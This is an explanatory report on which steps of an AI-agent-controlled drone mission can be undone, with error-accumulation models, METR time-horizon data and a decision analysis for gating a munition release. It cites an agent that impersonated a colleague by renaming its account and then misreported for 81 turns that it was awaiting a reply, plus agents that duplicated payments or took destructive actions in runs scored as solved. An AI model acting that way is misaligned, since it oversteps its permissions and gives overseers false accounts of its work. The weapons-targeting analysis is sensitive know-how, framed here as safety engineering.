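# Irreversible actions and recoverable errors in uncrewed vehicles controlled by AI agents

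## What can and cannot be undone on an uncrewed mission

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that travel with nobody on board. A person may steer one over a radio link, or an autopilot (a program that holds course, height and speed) may follow a route a person drew beforehand. In a newer arrangement, a large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, takes an instruction in ordinary words and chooses commands for the autopilot. A program that acts on the world through a model's choices is called an AI agent. Many agents do office work and programming, where mistakes usually do little harm because people can correct them afterwards, but if a vehicle bombs the wrong house, nobody can undo the harm. An agent controlling a vehicle will make some mistakes, so its designer has to know at which steps of a mission they can still be corrected.

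### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle called the agent loop, and each pass through the loop is a step. In each step, the language model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model judges the task done. For example, a programming agent fixing a fault might edit a file, run the tests, see that two fail, and edit the file again.

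On a drone, the agent's actions are flight commands. Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, describe an agent that turns an instruction to take off to five metres and then move three metres forward into two commands, which other software passes to the autopilot. The model writes the whole plan in one pass and replans only when a command reports failure, up to a limited number of times. They chose this design because calling the model again after every command slows the aircraft's response and exposes it to more invented or malformed commands. They acknowledge that an unreported failure can spoil all the steps that depend on it, and that the planner may not learn that a target has moved since it made the plan.

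In software, the agent loop can work with a fairly unreliable model, mostly because of the environment. Earlier versions of files are stored, and tests expose many errors within seconds. If a command fails, the agent can send it again. If the agent is unsure, it can stop and ask, and waiting an hour for an answer does not harm the files. A wrong step is a recoverable error if someone can reverse its effect or compensate for it before it causes lasting harm, even if doing so takes time or resources.

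Even on a desktop computer, an agent can safely undo or retry an action only under certain conditions. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change the same file, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Putting the saved copy back restored the original exactly but erased the second writer's work. They require for exact restoration that the earlier state was fully recorded, that it can be written back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, say that repeating a command is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, or if the receiving system can recognise a duplicate.

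### What the agent believes and what it has done

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its belief and the state of the world as its actions have left it. Belief consists of the instructions, observations and conclusions in the record that the model reads. Because this record is data, a programmer can always reset the agent's belief by cutting the record back to an earlier point. How much of the state of the world anyone can reset depends on the actions the agent has taken.

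Wang and colleagues retell a case in which restoring an agent's record would not undo what the agent had done. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An agent that carries an undetected error forward and acts on it in this way is in a contaminated state. Cutting the record back to before the error would remove the false belief that Alex had received the question, but the account would keep its new name.

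A reset can make things worse, because it removes the agent's memory of what it has done. Wang and colleagues point to agents that repeated payments after being restored to an earlier state. A drone agent restored to a moment before it dropped its munition would plan the rest of the flight as if it were still carrying it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some means of rollback in only 27 of them. Means of reversing effects outside the agent were the rarest.

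### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world. Some actions, such as reading a file or a drone's battery gauge, change nothing. They call these actions "idempotent", a term that elsewhere means only that repeating an action has no further effect. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, an agent can create a file and then delete it or, before take-off, load a new route into the autopilot and then restore the old one.

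A compensable action cannot be exactly reversed, but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. For example, someone can send a correction after a mistaken email, or cancel a ticket and pay the fee. Most flying is compensable. A drone that has gone to the wrong waypoint can fly to the right one, but the battery charge is spent and people on the ground may have seen it pass, so the flight already fails the third of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements.

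An action is irreversible if no later action can compensate for its effects, or can do so only at a prohibitive cost. Zhai and colleagues give a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup as examples. For a drone, the clear cases are releasing a weapon and crashing. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary screen applications, also counts physical effects that nobody can undo as irreversible. Its undo screen marks such steps so that users do not assume the undo button can reverse everything.

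The classes rank actions by the available remedy, not by how much harm they do. Waghmare and Sufi, who have their own five-class scheme for software tools, warn that a compensable action can do serious damage before the compensation takes effect. For example, if a drone strays into the path of an airliner, the error is recoverable only if the drone turns away in time.

Zhai and colleagues use the four classes to derive a proposition about what is lost when an agent takes an action that conflicts with what its user wants. If the action changed nothing, nothing is lost. If it was reversible, the loss is the effort of the inverse action, which is typically small. If it was compensable, some loss is unavoidable, and if it was irreversible, the agent can no longer satisfy the user fully. In this account the loss does not depend on the planner, so a better planner, a better prompt or a more capable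 model cannot reduce it once the agent has acted.

The proof takes four lines because each case follows from the definition of its class. This makes the proposition hard to dispute but also limits what it can establish. A better planner may well commit fewer wrong acts, but the proposition concerns only the consequences of such acts after they happen. The boundary of the last class is also partly a judgment, since somebody has to decide when a cost is prohibitive. Zhai and colleagues wrote about users who change their instructions halfway through a task, but their reasoning also applies to an agent's own errors, since it only requires a conflict between what the agent has done and what its user wants.

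The researchers propose giving tools a means of compensation, making actions reversible by default, and leaving irreversible steps until late. They tested the effect of timing on simulated office tasks, with a scripted stand-in for the model. A correction that arrived before the first compensable or irreversible action could be absorbed without penalty. When it arrived after the last such action, every strategy, including a complete restart, finished at about 3 on a five-point quality scale. Because the tools were scripted, this result mostly follows from how the simulation was set up, but it gives a concrete illustration of the case for delay. Weapon designers have a counterpart to the first remedy in the wave-off, an order that makes a weapon already in flight break off its attack, though this is not available for a bomb that simply falls.

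### Where vehicles differ from software

Whether a flight command can be undone depends on the situation in which the agent gives it. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a study of a simple formal language for planning problems, defines an action as uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it whatever the state in which it took place. The command "continue for one minute" does not meet this definition. Suppose a drone that can fly for thirty minutes on a full battery is five minutes from home and flying away from it. With half its charge, it has fifteen minutes of flight left; after one more minute outward, it has fourteen and needs six to get back. With a fifth of its charge, it has six minutes left, and the same command leaves it with five, so it can no longer get home.

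*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) proposes measuring reversibility by whether an agent can return to its earlier state within a given budget. In its example, every action of a shopping agent costs one unit, except returning goods, which costs ten. Getting from a placed order back to a filled cart costs three units if the goods have not shipped (cancel, search, add the item again) and twelve if they have.

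Both figures assume that everything goes well on the way back. Canonaco and colleagues call this kind of figure the weak budget, the least that a successful recovery could require. The strong budget is the most that recovery could require, whatever happens. It has no upper limit for the order, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to put it back into the cart. Their theory still classes the order as reversible because it assumes "fairness", which means that an agent that tries often enough will eventually meet every possible outcome, including success. A drone cannot keep trying, because each failed approach to a landing pad in gusty wind uses charge, and after a few of them there is none left. An aircraft therefore needs a strong budget smaller than the energy on board, and a weak budget, such as the energy needed to fly home in still air, is a poor guide. Canonaco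 and colleagues suggest that an agent without an acceptable strong budget should ask a person before it acts.

Ordinary autopilots already make a rough estimate of whether the aircraft can still get home. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, in the manual for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes a function that turns the aircraft back when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to climb, return, descend and land, plus a margin. The operator has to switch this function on; under other settings, PX4 only issues a warning. An older edition of the manual, PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, lists battery levels at which the response changes from returning to landing immediately, wherever the aircraft is.

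The second difference is that a vehicle uses energy while it waits. PX4's *Hold Mode* describes a mode for pausing in which a multicopter hovers and a fixed-wing aircraft circles, since its wings carry it only while it moves. PX4's *Hold Mode (Fixed-Wing)* adds that the aircraft must have an estimate of its position and that wind and flight time must be within limits, so an attempt to pause in flight can fail.

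Zhai and colleagues leave elapsed time out of the agent's state, arguing that it can't be recovered and plays no part in deciding how far to roll back. That is reasonable for an office agent, but a drone uses up charge as time passes, and the remaining charge determines what it can still undo. Fewer actions therefore belong to the harmless first class, since even hovering for a minute to take a better photograph leaves the drone with less charge to recover from later errors. Some designers respond by keeping the slow model out of routine flight. *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) describes software on the drone that keeps the mission moving and consults a remote model only when progress stalls or the situation is ambiguous. The software checks the model's answer before acting on it.

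The third difference is that the commitment point, the last moment at which anyone can still call off a final step, tends to come before any effect is visible. The shopping example is a mild case, since the buyer can no longer cancel cheaply once the parcel leaves the warehouse, before it arrives. A munition dropped from 100 metres takes about four and a half seconds to reach the ground, ignoring air resistance. The camera shows an undamaged target throughout the fall, so an agent that checks the result during that time finds nothing wrong. An aircraft that sinks too fast close to the ground may be unrecoverable before it touches anything. A drone that passes the limit of its return range flies on exactly as before and is lost many minutes later.

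Wang and colleagues note that a missing confirmation does not show that an action failed, because the confirmation can get lost after the action has gone through. They cite a test called UndoBench, in which agents that simply retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A drone with several bombs and a poor link to its release mechanism could drop a second bomb in this way. The feedback that lets a programming agent correct its mistakes comes too late for such steps, so any check has to happen before the commitment point. Such a check is called a gate, and either a person or a machine can make it.

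### A mission in twenty steps

An invented mission illustrates these distinctions. A reusable multicopter carries one unguided munition, which cannot be called off after release. The target is too far away for a round trip, so the drone takes off from one site and lands at another, further forward. The geofence in the fourth step is a boundary that the autopilot will not cross.

| Step | Action | Remedy for a mistake | Kind |
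|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the order and the map | Read them again | Recoverable |
| 2 | Check charge, radio link and munition | Check again | Recoverable |
| 3 | Load the route into the autopilot | Load a corrected route | Recoverable |
| 4 | Set the height limit and the geofence | Set them again | Recoverable |
| 5 | Take off | Land at the launch site | Recoverable |
| 6 | Fly to the first waypoint | Fly back | Recoverable |
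| 7 | Compare position with a landmark | Compare again | Recoverable |
| 8 | Fly to the second waypoint | Fly back | Recoverable |
| 9 | Compare charge with distance to the landing site | Work it out again | Recoverable |
| 10 | Fly beyond the range from which the drone can return | None | **Final** |
| 11 | Fly to the search area | Change course | Recoverable |
| 12 | Search the area with the camera | Search again | Recoverable |
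| 13 | Pick out the target | Pick another, or none | Recoverable |
| 14 | View the target from a second angle | Look again | Recoverable |
| 15 | Choose the approach | Choose another | Recoverable |
| 16 | Fly to the release position | Fly away | Recoverable |
| 17 | Release the munition | None | **Final** |
| 18 | Photograph the result | Photograph it again | Recoverable |
| 19 | Fly to the landing site and line up | Climb away and line up again | Recoverable |
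| 20 | Touch down | None | **Final** |

Seventeen steps are recoverable and three are final, and the calculation of the mission's failure risk depends on this split. The split is a simplification, since a bad take-off can also wreck the aircraft, and a drone that lands well can take off again with a fresh battery. Touching down counts as final because a bad landing can't be corrected. The tenth step counts as final because it limits later recovery, though it harms nobody and an agent could easily treat it as ordinary flight. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that, for agents in general, an early irreversible action limits the corrections available later. After the tenth step, the drone can repeat a search or fly a second approach only while it has enough charge to reach the forward site.

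An irreversible error can also begin in an earlier, reversible step. If the agent mistakes a farm vehicle for its target at step 13, it can still correct the mistake at steps 14, 15 and 16, using only a little battery charge. If nothing in those steps reveals the mistake, the agent reaches step 17 with the wrong target and may carry out the release on the farm vehicle, even if it executes that step flawlessly.

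## Theory: how errors add up when some steps are final

If an agent has N steps to complete and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it gets them all right is p^N. On a long task, this chance is low even for a careful agent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, an 82% chance of completing twenty, and a slightly less than 50% chance of completing 69.

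Wang and colleagues present this formula only as a baseline. It ignores the chance that an agent recovers from an error and still succeeds. Errors may also depend on each other, which can make the true figure higher or lower than p^N. Suppose one run in a hundred starts from a misread order that makes every step wrong, and all other runs are error-free. Each step is then right 99% of the time, and so is the whole run, however long it is. If instead every run of a hundred steps contained exactly one error, at a random place, each step would still be right 99% of the time, but no run would be error-free.

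A more general formula uses the hazard, which is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed before. The chance of getting through N steps is (1 − h1) × (1 − h2) × … × (1 − hN), where h1 is the hazard at the first step, h2 at the second, and so on. This holds for any agent because it follows from the definition of the hazard. The baseline p^N is the special case in which the hazard is always 1 − p. To apply the formula to a particular agent, one has to know how its hazard changes with what has already happened in the run.

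### Clean, contaminated and failed

Wang and colleagues model the effect of an error as a chain of three states. A run is clean, contaminated (the agent carries an undetected error forward) or irreversibly failed. At each step, the probability of moving to another state is fixed and depends only on the current state.

| State now | Clean after the next step | Contaminated after it | Failed after it |
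|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the rate at which a clean run picks up an error and becomes contaminated, r is the rate at which the agent notices and repairs an error, and b is the rate at which a contaminated run turns into an irreversible failure. A clean run must become contaminated before it can fail.

Let C be the chance that the run is clean at a given step and X the chance that it is contaminated. One step later, the chance of being clean is (1 − q)C + rX and the chance of being contaminated is qC + (1 − r − b)X. Starting from C = 1 and X = 0 and applying both formulas a hundred times gives C and X after a hundred steps, and their sum is the chance that the run has survived. Wang and colleagues did this with the illustrative values q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, and compared an agent that never recovers with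 one that repairs a quarter of its outstanding errors at each step. The other rows of the next table follow from the same formulas.

| Recovery rate r | Survived after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Recovery has such a large effect because a contaminated run can be repaired before it fails. At r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, repair comes first in five cases out of six (0.25 divided by 0.30). The agent makes about 2.7 errors in a hundred steps, and each has a one-in-six chance of being fatal. At r = 0, every error is fatal if the run goes on long enough. Without recovery, the agent would have to cut its error rate from 3% to less than 0.6% per step to reach a 0.64 probability of survival.

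### Moving the danger to the commitment points

In Wang and colleagues' chain, a contaminated run has the same probability, b, of failing at every step. That suits an office agent, which might send a message or delete a record at any time. A drone that has recorded the wrong target can fly for several minutes before it releases its munition and causes harm. For a vehicle, it is therefore more realistic to set b to zero between commitment points, so that contamination can lead to failure only at those points.

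When b is zero, runs move back and forth between clean and contaminated, and the share of contaminated runs settles at the level where as many runs become contaminated at each step as recover. If s is that share, then q(1 − s) = rs, so s = q/(q + r). For q = 0.03 and r = 0.25, this is 0.03/0.28, or about 11%. If all runs start clean, the share reaches 10% within nine steps.

If nothing checks the drone at the commitment point, about 11% of missions reach the irreversible step with an error. A gate that misses one error in ten reduces this to about 1.1%. The errors can come from any earlier step, as with the farm vehicle mistaken for a target, and any that are still undetected at the irreversible step become permanent.

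The formula also implies that a designer can lower the 11% only by including steps before the commitment point that can reveal errors without adding any. Flying on for longer does not lower it, because ordinary steps add new errors as fast as the agent repairs old ones. Three error-revealing steps that add no errors would bring the share down to 4.5% (11% multiplied by 0.75 three times). In the twenty-step mission, viewing the target from a second angle is almost such a step, apart from the charge it uses.

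A single recovery rate also hides the fact that some errors are much harder to notice than others. Suppose an agent makes obvious and obscure errors equally often, but at each step repairs half of the obvious ones and only a twentieth of the obscure ones. Obscure errors then last ten times as long, so they make up ten out of every eleven errors that reach the gate. Misreading a battery gauge is an obvious error, because the next reading contradicts it. Mistaking a farm vehicle for a military one from above is harder to notice, since the vehicle may look military in every picture. A designer who measures a gate's miss rate on a representative sample of all errors will therefore overrate the gate, because the errors it has to catch in service are those that earlier checks have missed. The later discussion of safety standards covers whether a second gate would catch what the first one misses.

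Errors can also become harder to repair with age. *MarkovSim* is an agent that builds computer simulations in stages and checks each stage before building on it. In the 18 runs described in *MarkovSim* (2026), the agent made 134 repairs, of which 117 stayed within the stage where the fault lay. The other 17 were attempts to repair eight faults that had passed their own stage's check and become part of the accepted work, about two attempts per fault. One of them damaged the simulation so badly that the run ended without a result. Eight faults are too few to estimate how fast r declines, but it might decline because the agent also has to rebuild any later work that rests on a fault.

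### The twenty-step mission in numbers

The invented mission has seventeen recoverable steps and three final ones: flying beyond the return range, releasing the munition and touching down. If the agent has a 2% chance of error at each step, recoverable or final, and never recovers from an error, it completes the mission without one 67% of the time (0.98^20). The three final steps then account for 15% of the hazard (3/20).

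Now suppose the agent repairs 90% of its errors on the seventeen recoverable steps. Each of those steps then has a 0.2% chance of leaving a lasting error, while each of the three final steps stays at 2%. The mission succeeds 91% of the time (0.998^17 × 0.98^3). The recoverable steps contribute 3.4 percentage points of hazard and the final steps contribute 6, which is about 64% of the total. The final steps' share rises because recovery removes most of the hazard from the other steps while theirs stays the same.

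The assumed repair rate of 90% is generous for some agents. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps in long tasks with software tools, with another model judging each step. At that rate, the twenty-step mission would succeed 71% of the time, only slightly more often than with no recovery. Larger models may do much better, so the 71% is not an estimate for current drone agents.

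A flat repair rate also leaves out the deadline. An error in picking out the target at step 13 can be repaired only at steps 14, 15 and 16. If the agent repairs a quarter of its outstanding errors at each step, it has a 58% chance of repairing this one before the release. Without a gate, it has no chance of repairing an error made at step 16. Repairing 90% of errors at this rate takes eight further steps, and no part of the mission leaves that many for every error. With q = 0.02 and r = 0.25, the chain gives a mission success rate of 79% if any error still present at a final step counts as a failure. Adding a gate before each final step raises the rate to 93%, if the gate catches nine in ten earlier errors and the agent can correct those it catches.

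| Recovery on the seventeen recoverable steps | Mission succeeds | Hazard from errors made at the three final steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 15% |
| 19% of errors repaired | 71.2% | 18% |
| A quarter of outstanding errors repaired per step, no gates | 79.2% | 26% |
| The same, with gates that miss one error in ten | 92.6% | 78% |
| 90% of errors repaired | 91.0% | 64% |
| 90% repaired, and error rate at final steps halved to 1% | 93.8% | 47% |
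| All errors repaired | 94.1% | 100% |

The last two rows can help a designer decide where to focus. Perfect recovery on the seventeen recoverable steps would raise the success rate from 91.0% to at most 94.1%, because the three final steps would still succeed together only 0.98^3 of the time. Halving the error rate on those three steps would raise it almost as much. An agent loop reduces failures only at the steps between final ones, so as the loop improves, a growing share of the remaining risk comes from the final steps.

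### When another try makes things worse

The standard remedy for an unreliable agent is to let it try again. If an agent solves a programming task 60% of the time and can tell whether it has succeeded, three independent tries will succeed 94% of the time, because all three fail only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. This holds only if one success is enough and a failed try does no damage.

Repeated weapon releases meet neither condition. Every release has to be right, and a later correct one does not make up for an earlier wrong one. If 2% of releases go wrong, the chance of at least one wrong release in fifty is 64% (1 − 0.98^50). More releases push the probability of a bad outcome towards one, whereas more attempts in the programming case do the same for a good outcome. An error rate that seems small in a single test can therefore be unacceptable for a fleet.

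For many actions, most failed attempts are harmless but a few are not. For example, a drone might land successfully on 60% of its approaches, break off safely on 38% and crash on 2%. If it can make up to three approaches, its chance of landing rises to 91% and its chance of crashing rises to 3%. Whether the extra approaches are worthwhile depends on how much worse a crash is than failing to land, and on how much battery charge each approach uses. They are clearly right for a cargo drone that will otherwise run out of power.

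Retrying also requires the agent to know that the first try failed. Attaching a unique key to each command guards against the duplicated commands described earlier, because the receiving system can discard copies. In LIMBO, another test that Wang and colleagues cite, this cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. A weapon's release mechanism could likewise ignore a command whose key it has already acted on. That would prevent an accidental second release, but not a first release on the wrong target.

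### Does the hazard stay constant?

The calculations above assume fixed rates. The best-known attempt to test that assumption on real agents uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR gives models software tasks and records how long people need for the same tasks. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

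Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for every minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then declines exponentially with task length. By analogy with radioactive decay, the agent's half-life is its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks. One would expect an exponential decline if a task has many parts, a failure in any part can end the attempt, and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake.

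Under this model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, 90% of the time on tasks about a seventh as long, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Ord compared the 80% rule with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, whose horizon was 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The rule predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which he considered close enough given the noise in the data.

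People did not fit the model as well. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% on tasks of twelve hours. Ord put the constant-hazard prediction for twelve hours at 6.25%, but twelve hours is eight half-lives, so by his own squaring rule it should be about 0.4%. The gap between people and the model was therefore much larger than he stated. He suggested that people might be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve might mix people of different ability.

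In February 2026, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, a survival curve with an extra parameter, k, that sets whether the hazard rises or falls. The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls when k is below 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord was convinced because every model deviated in the same direction. A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

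With a falling hazard, agents succeed more often on very long tasks than they would with a constant hazard, and less often on short ones. At four times its 50% horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds about 20% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. Its 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth under a constant hazard. The change in the 99% horizon is what matters for weapon release and landing, because nobody would accept a 50% success rate for them. But Ord warns that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. He calls horizons at this level of reliability "deeply uncertain".

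### Falling across tasks, rising after an error

A falling hazard is compatible with errors making failure more likely, because the two findings concern different averages. Errors make failure more likely in the three-state chain, and direct measurements show a similar effect. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), for example, agents doing software engineering went wrong on 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step and on 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one.

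Ord had already described the mechanism in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a hazard of 10% per step, and half are easy, with a hazard of 1%. The average hazard at the first step is 5.5%. After twenty steps, most attempts at hard tasks have failed, and easy tasks make up 87% of those still running. The average hazard has therefore fallen to 2.2%, although no task has become safer.

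Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. The average hazard among surviving runs can fall from step to step even when an error raises the hazard of a particular run. This happens because runs with errors tend to fail and leave the average, so the survivors are mostly runs that had easy tasks or no errors. METR's data can't separate these effects because they record whether an agent completed a task of a given length, not when an attempt went wrong.

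Under Ord's corrected model, therefore, an hour of flight without a visible failure is no reason to trust a drone more. In Wang and colleagues' chain, surviving for a long time is weak evidence that a run is clean, because some contaminated runs fail along the way. When contamination can do harm only at a commitment point, surviving until that point is not evidence that a run is clean, because contaminated runs all survive until then too.

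### Where METR's measurements stood in 2026

Ord's first paper used data that are now outdated, with a best horizon of about an hour and a doubling time of seven months. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, down from 109 days with the old set. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for setting the upper bound. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI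 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

These gains are large, but they are weak evidence of reliability at the level a final step needs. If we take Claude Opus 4.6's twelve-hour 50% horizon at face value, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes of human work with a constant hazard, or about 37 seconds with a Weibull curve and a k of 0.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizon, because an estimate would need many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on the method. Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks, because the 50% and 80% figures come from one curve with two parameters. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon (METR, 2026).

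The tasks themselves are a second reason for caution. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes a list from METR's original paper of ways in which its tasks differ from real work, including that very few of them punish mistakes. The horizons thus measure success where nearly every step is recoverable, and an agent can achieve a long horizon by making many errors and repairing them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, adds that at 80% success the horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than projections from METR's chart. The essay's data also come from software and research, so they do not fill the gap for vehicles.

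### Independence, invented rates and unequal harm

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests whether steps fail independently, as p^N assumes, using 23,392 runs by ten models. The model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If steps failed independently, it would complete 33.0% of tasks about four times as long (0.758^4), but it completed only 22.2%. The researchers conclude that errors at different steps are positively correlated, so one failure makes others more likely.

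The shortfall doesn't support that conclusion. If steps merely tended to fail together, as in the example of the misread order, more runs would be entirely right and the success rate would be above the baseline. A rate below the baseline means that later parts go wrong more often even when the earlier parts seem to have gone well. Long tasks may be harder throughout, or an error may pass unnoticed in one part and spoil the next. There is some evidence in the study for the first explanation. With another model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest, and a first subtask can't inherit an error from an earlier one. Qwen3 30B fell below the baseline, but the average for the ten models was above it. Their average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the fourth power of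 the short-task average is about 34%. The independence assumption is evidently wrong, and because it can err in either direction, p^N is not a safe lower limit on the success rate.

The rates q, r and b have a weaker basis than the structure of the chain. Wang and colleagues label their curves as computed illustrations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which also uses an error rate of 0.03 in a chain model of step-by-step reasoning, calls the chain "a modelling choice whose adequacy is an empirical question". The 3.0% error rate after a correct step in software engineering happens to match q, but the same study found 5.3% for agents operating a computer screen. Neither figure comes from a vehicle. The recovery rate r is even harder to estimate. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues read in full, no response removed the faulty state. This does not show that r is zero, because the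 sample excludes runs in which the agent recovered and went on to succeed.

These estimates depend heavily on the invented values. With q at 0.03, lowering r from 0.25 to 0.10 raises the share of contaminated missions at the commitment point from 11% to 23%, and raising it to 0.50 lowers the share to 6%. A gate that misses one error in ten would therefore let between 0.6% and 2.3% of all missions proceed with an error. That range is too wide to justify certifying a weapon. The comparison between final and recoverable steps depends less on the invented values. If the agent errs equally often at every step, a final step contributes more hazard than a recoverable one for any repair rate above zero.

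The assumption that all failures are equally severe is the most misleading one when people use the result to choose between designs. Success rates count every failure once. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved had taken an irreversible, destructive action. The twenty-step calculation has the same defect, because it gives equal weight to a broken landing leg and a bomb dropped on a farm. Halving the error rate at either touchdown or release raises the mission's success rate from 91.0% to 91.9%. But if a wrong release is a thousand times as bad as a lost drone, the touchdown improvement prevents an average loss of 0.01 drones per mission, while the release improvement prevents a loss equivalent to 10 drones.

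## Theory: when to act, wait or ask if a mistake is final

While a drone waits at a gate before a final step, it uses up charge and its target may drive away. A designer deciding whether to include a gate has to weigh the harm from this delay against the harm from the mistakes the gate would catch. Economists worked out how to make this comparison in the 1970s, for construction projects that nobody could reverse.

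### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes when to develop land if development is permanent and its effects are uncertain. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model with two periods. In the first period, the owner either develops the land or leaves it alone. At the start of the second, the owner learns what each use is worth and can choose again if the land is still undeveloped.

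Suppose developed land will be worth 10 in the second period, and preserved land will be worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability. Preserved land is worth 8 on average, so an owner who looks only at averages develops at once. An owner who waits can develop the land if its preserved value is 0 and keep it if that value is 16, which gives 13 on average. The freedom to choose later is worth 3 (13 − 10), so the owner should wait if going without the development for the first period costs less than 3.

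In general, if D and P are the second-period values of developing and preserving, the option value is E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]), where E is the average over all possible outcomes. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts can't do worse on average than choosing before. Fisher points out that it does not depend on an aversion to risk, so an owner who cares only about the average result should still wait.

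Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for investors, who should commit only when waiting costs more than the information it provides is expected to be worth.

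Waiting has no such value if the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whatever the owner decides. A drone usually has to do something to get the information, such as viewing the target from another side. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. It added that some of its conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree, but this doesn't affect a weapon release, which either happens or does not.

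### One release decision

Suppose a right strike is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −20, and the target is right with probability 0.97. Releasing the weapon at once is worth 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 on average. A gate that blocks 90% of wrong strikes and no right ones reduces the share of missions that end in a wrong strike from 3% to 0.3%. This raises the average to 0.97 − 0.003 × 20 = 0.91, minus the value lost to the delay, so the gate is worth using if that loss is less than 0.54.

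The 0.54 is the harm that the gate prevents (0.9 × 0.03 × 20), so the general rule is to check if

delay cost < catch rate × error probability × loss from an error.

If the gate also rejects some right targets, the left-hand side must include the value of those lost strikes. Here, a gate that caused no delay would be worth using even if it rejected more than half of all right targets, because a missed strike does so much less harm than a wrong one.

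The rule compares checking with releasing unchecked, but a drone can also go home with its munition, an option worth 0 in this example. When the target is doubtful enough, going home is better than an unchecked release, and checking must then be worth more than 0 to be the best option.

| Chance that the target is wrong | Release at once | Release only if the gate passes it | Most that the delay may cost |
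|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 5% | −0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −5.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40% | −7.40 | −0.20 | Go home without checking |

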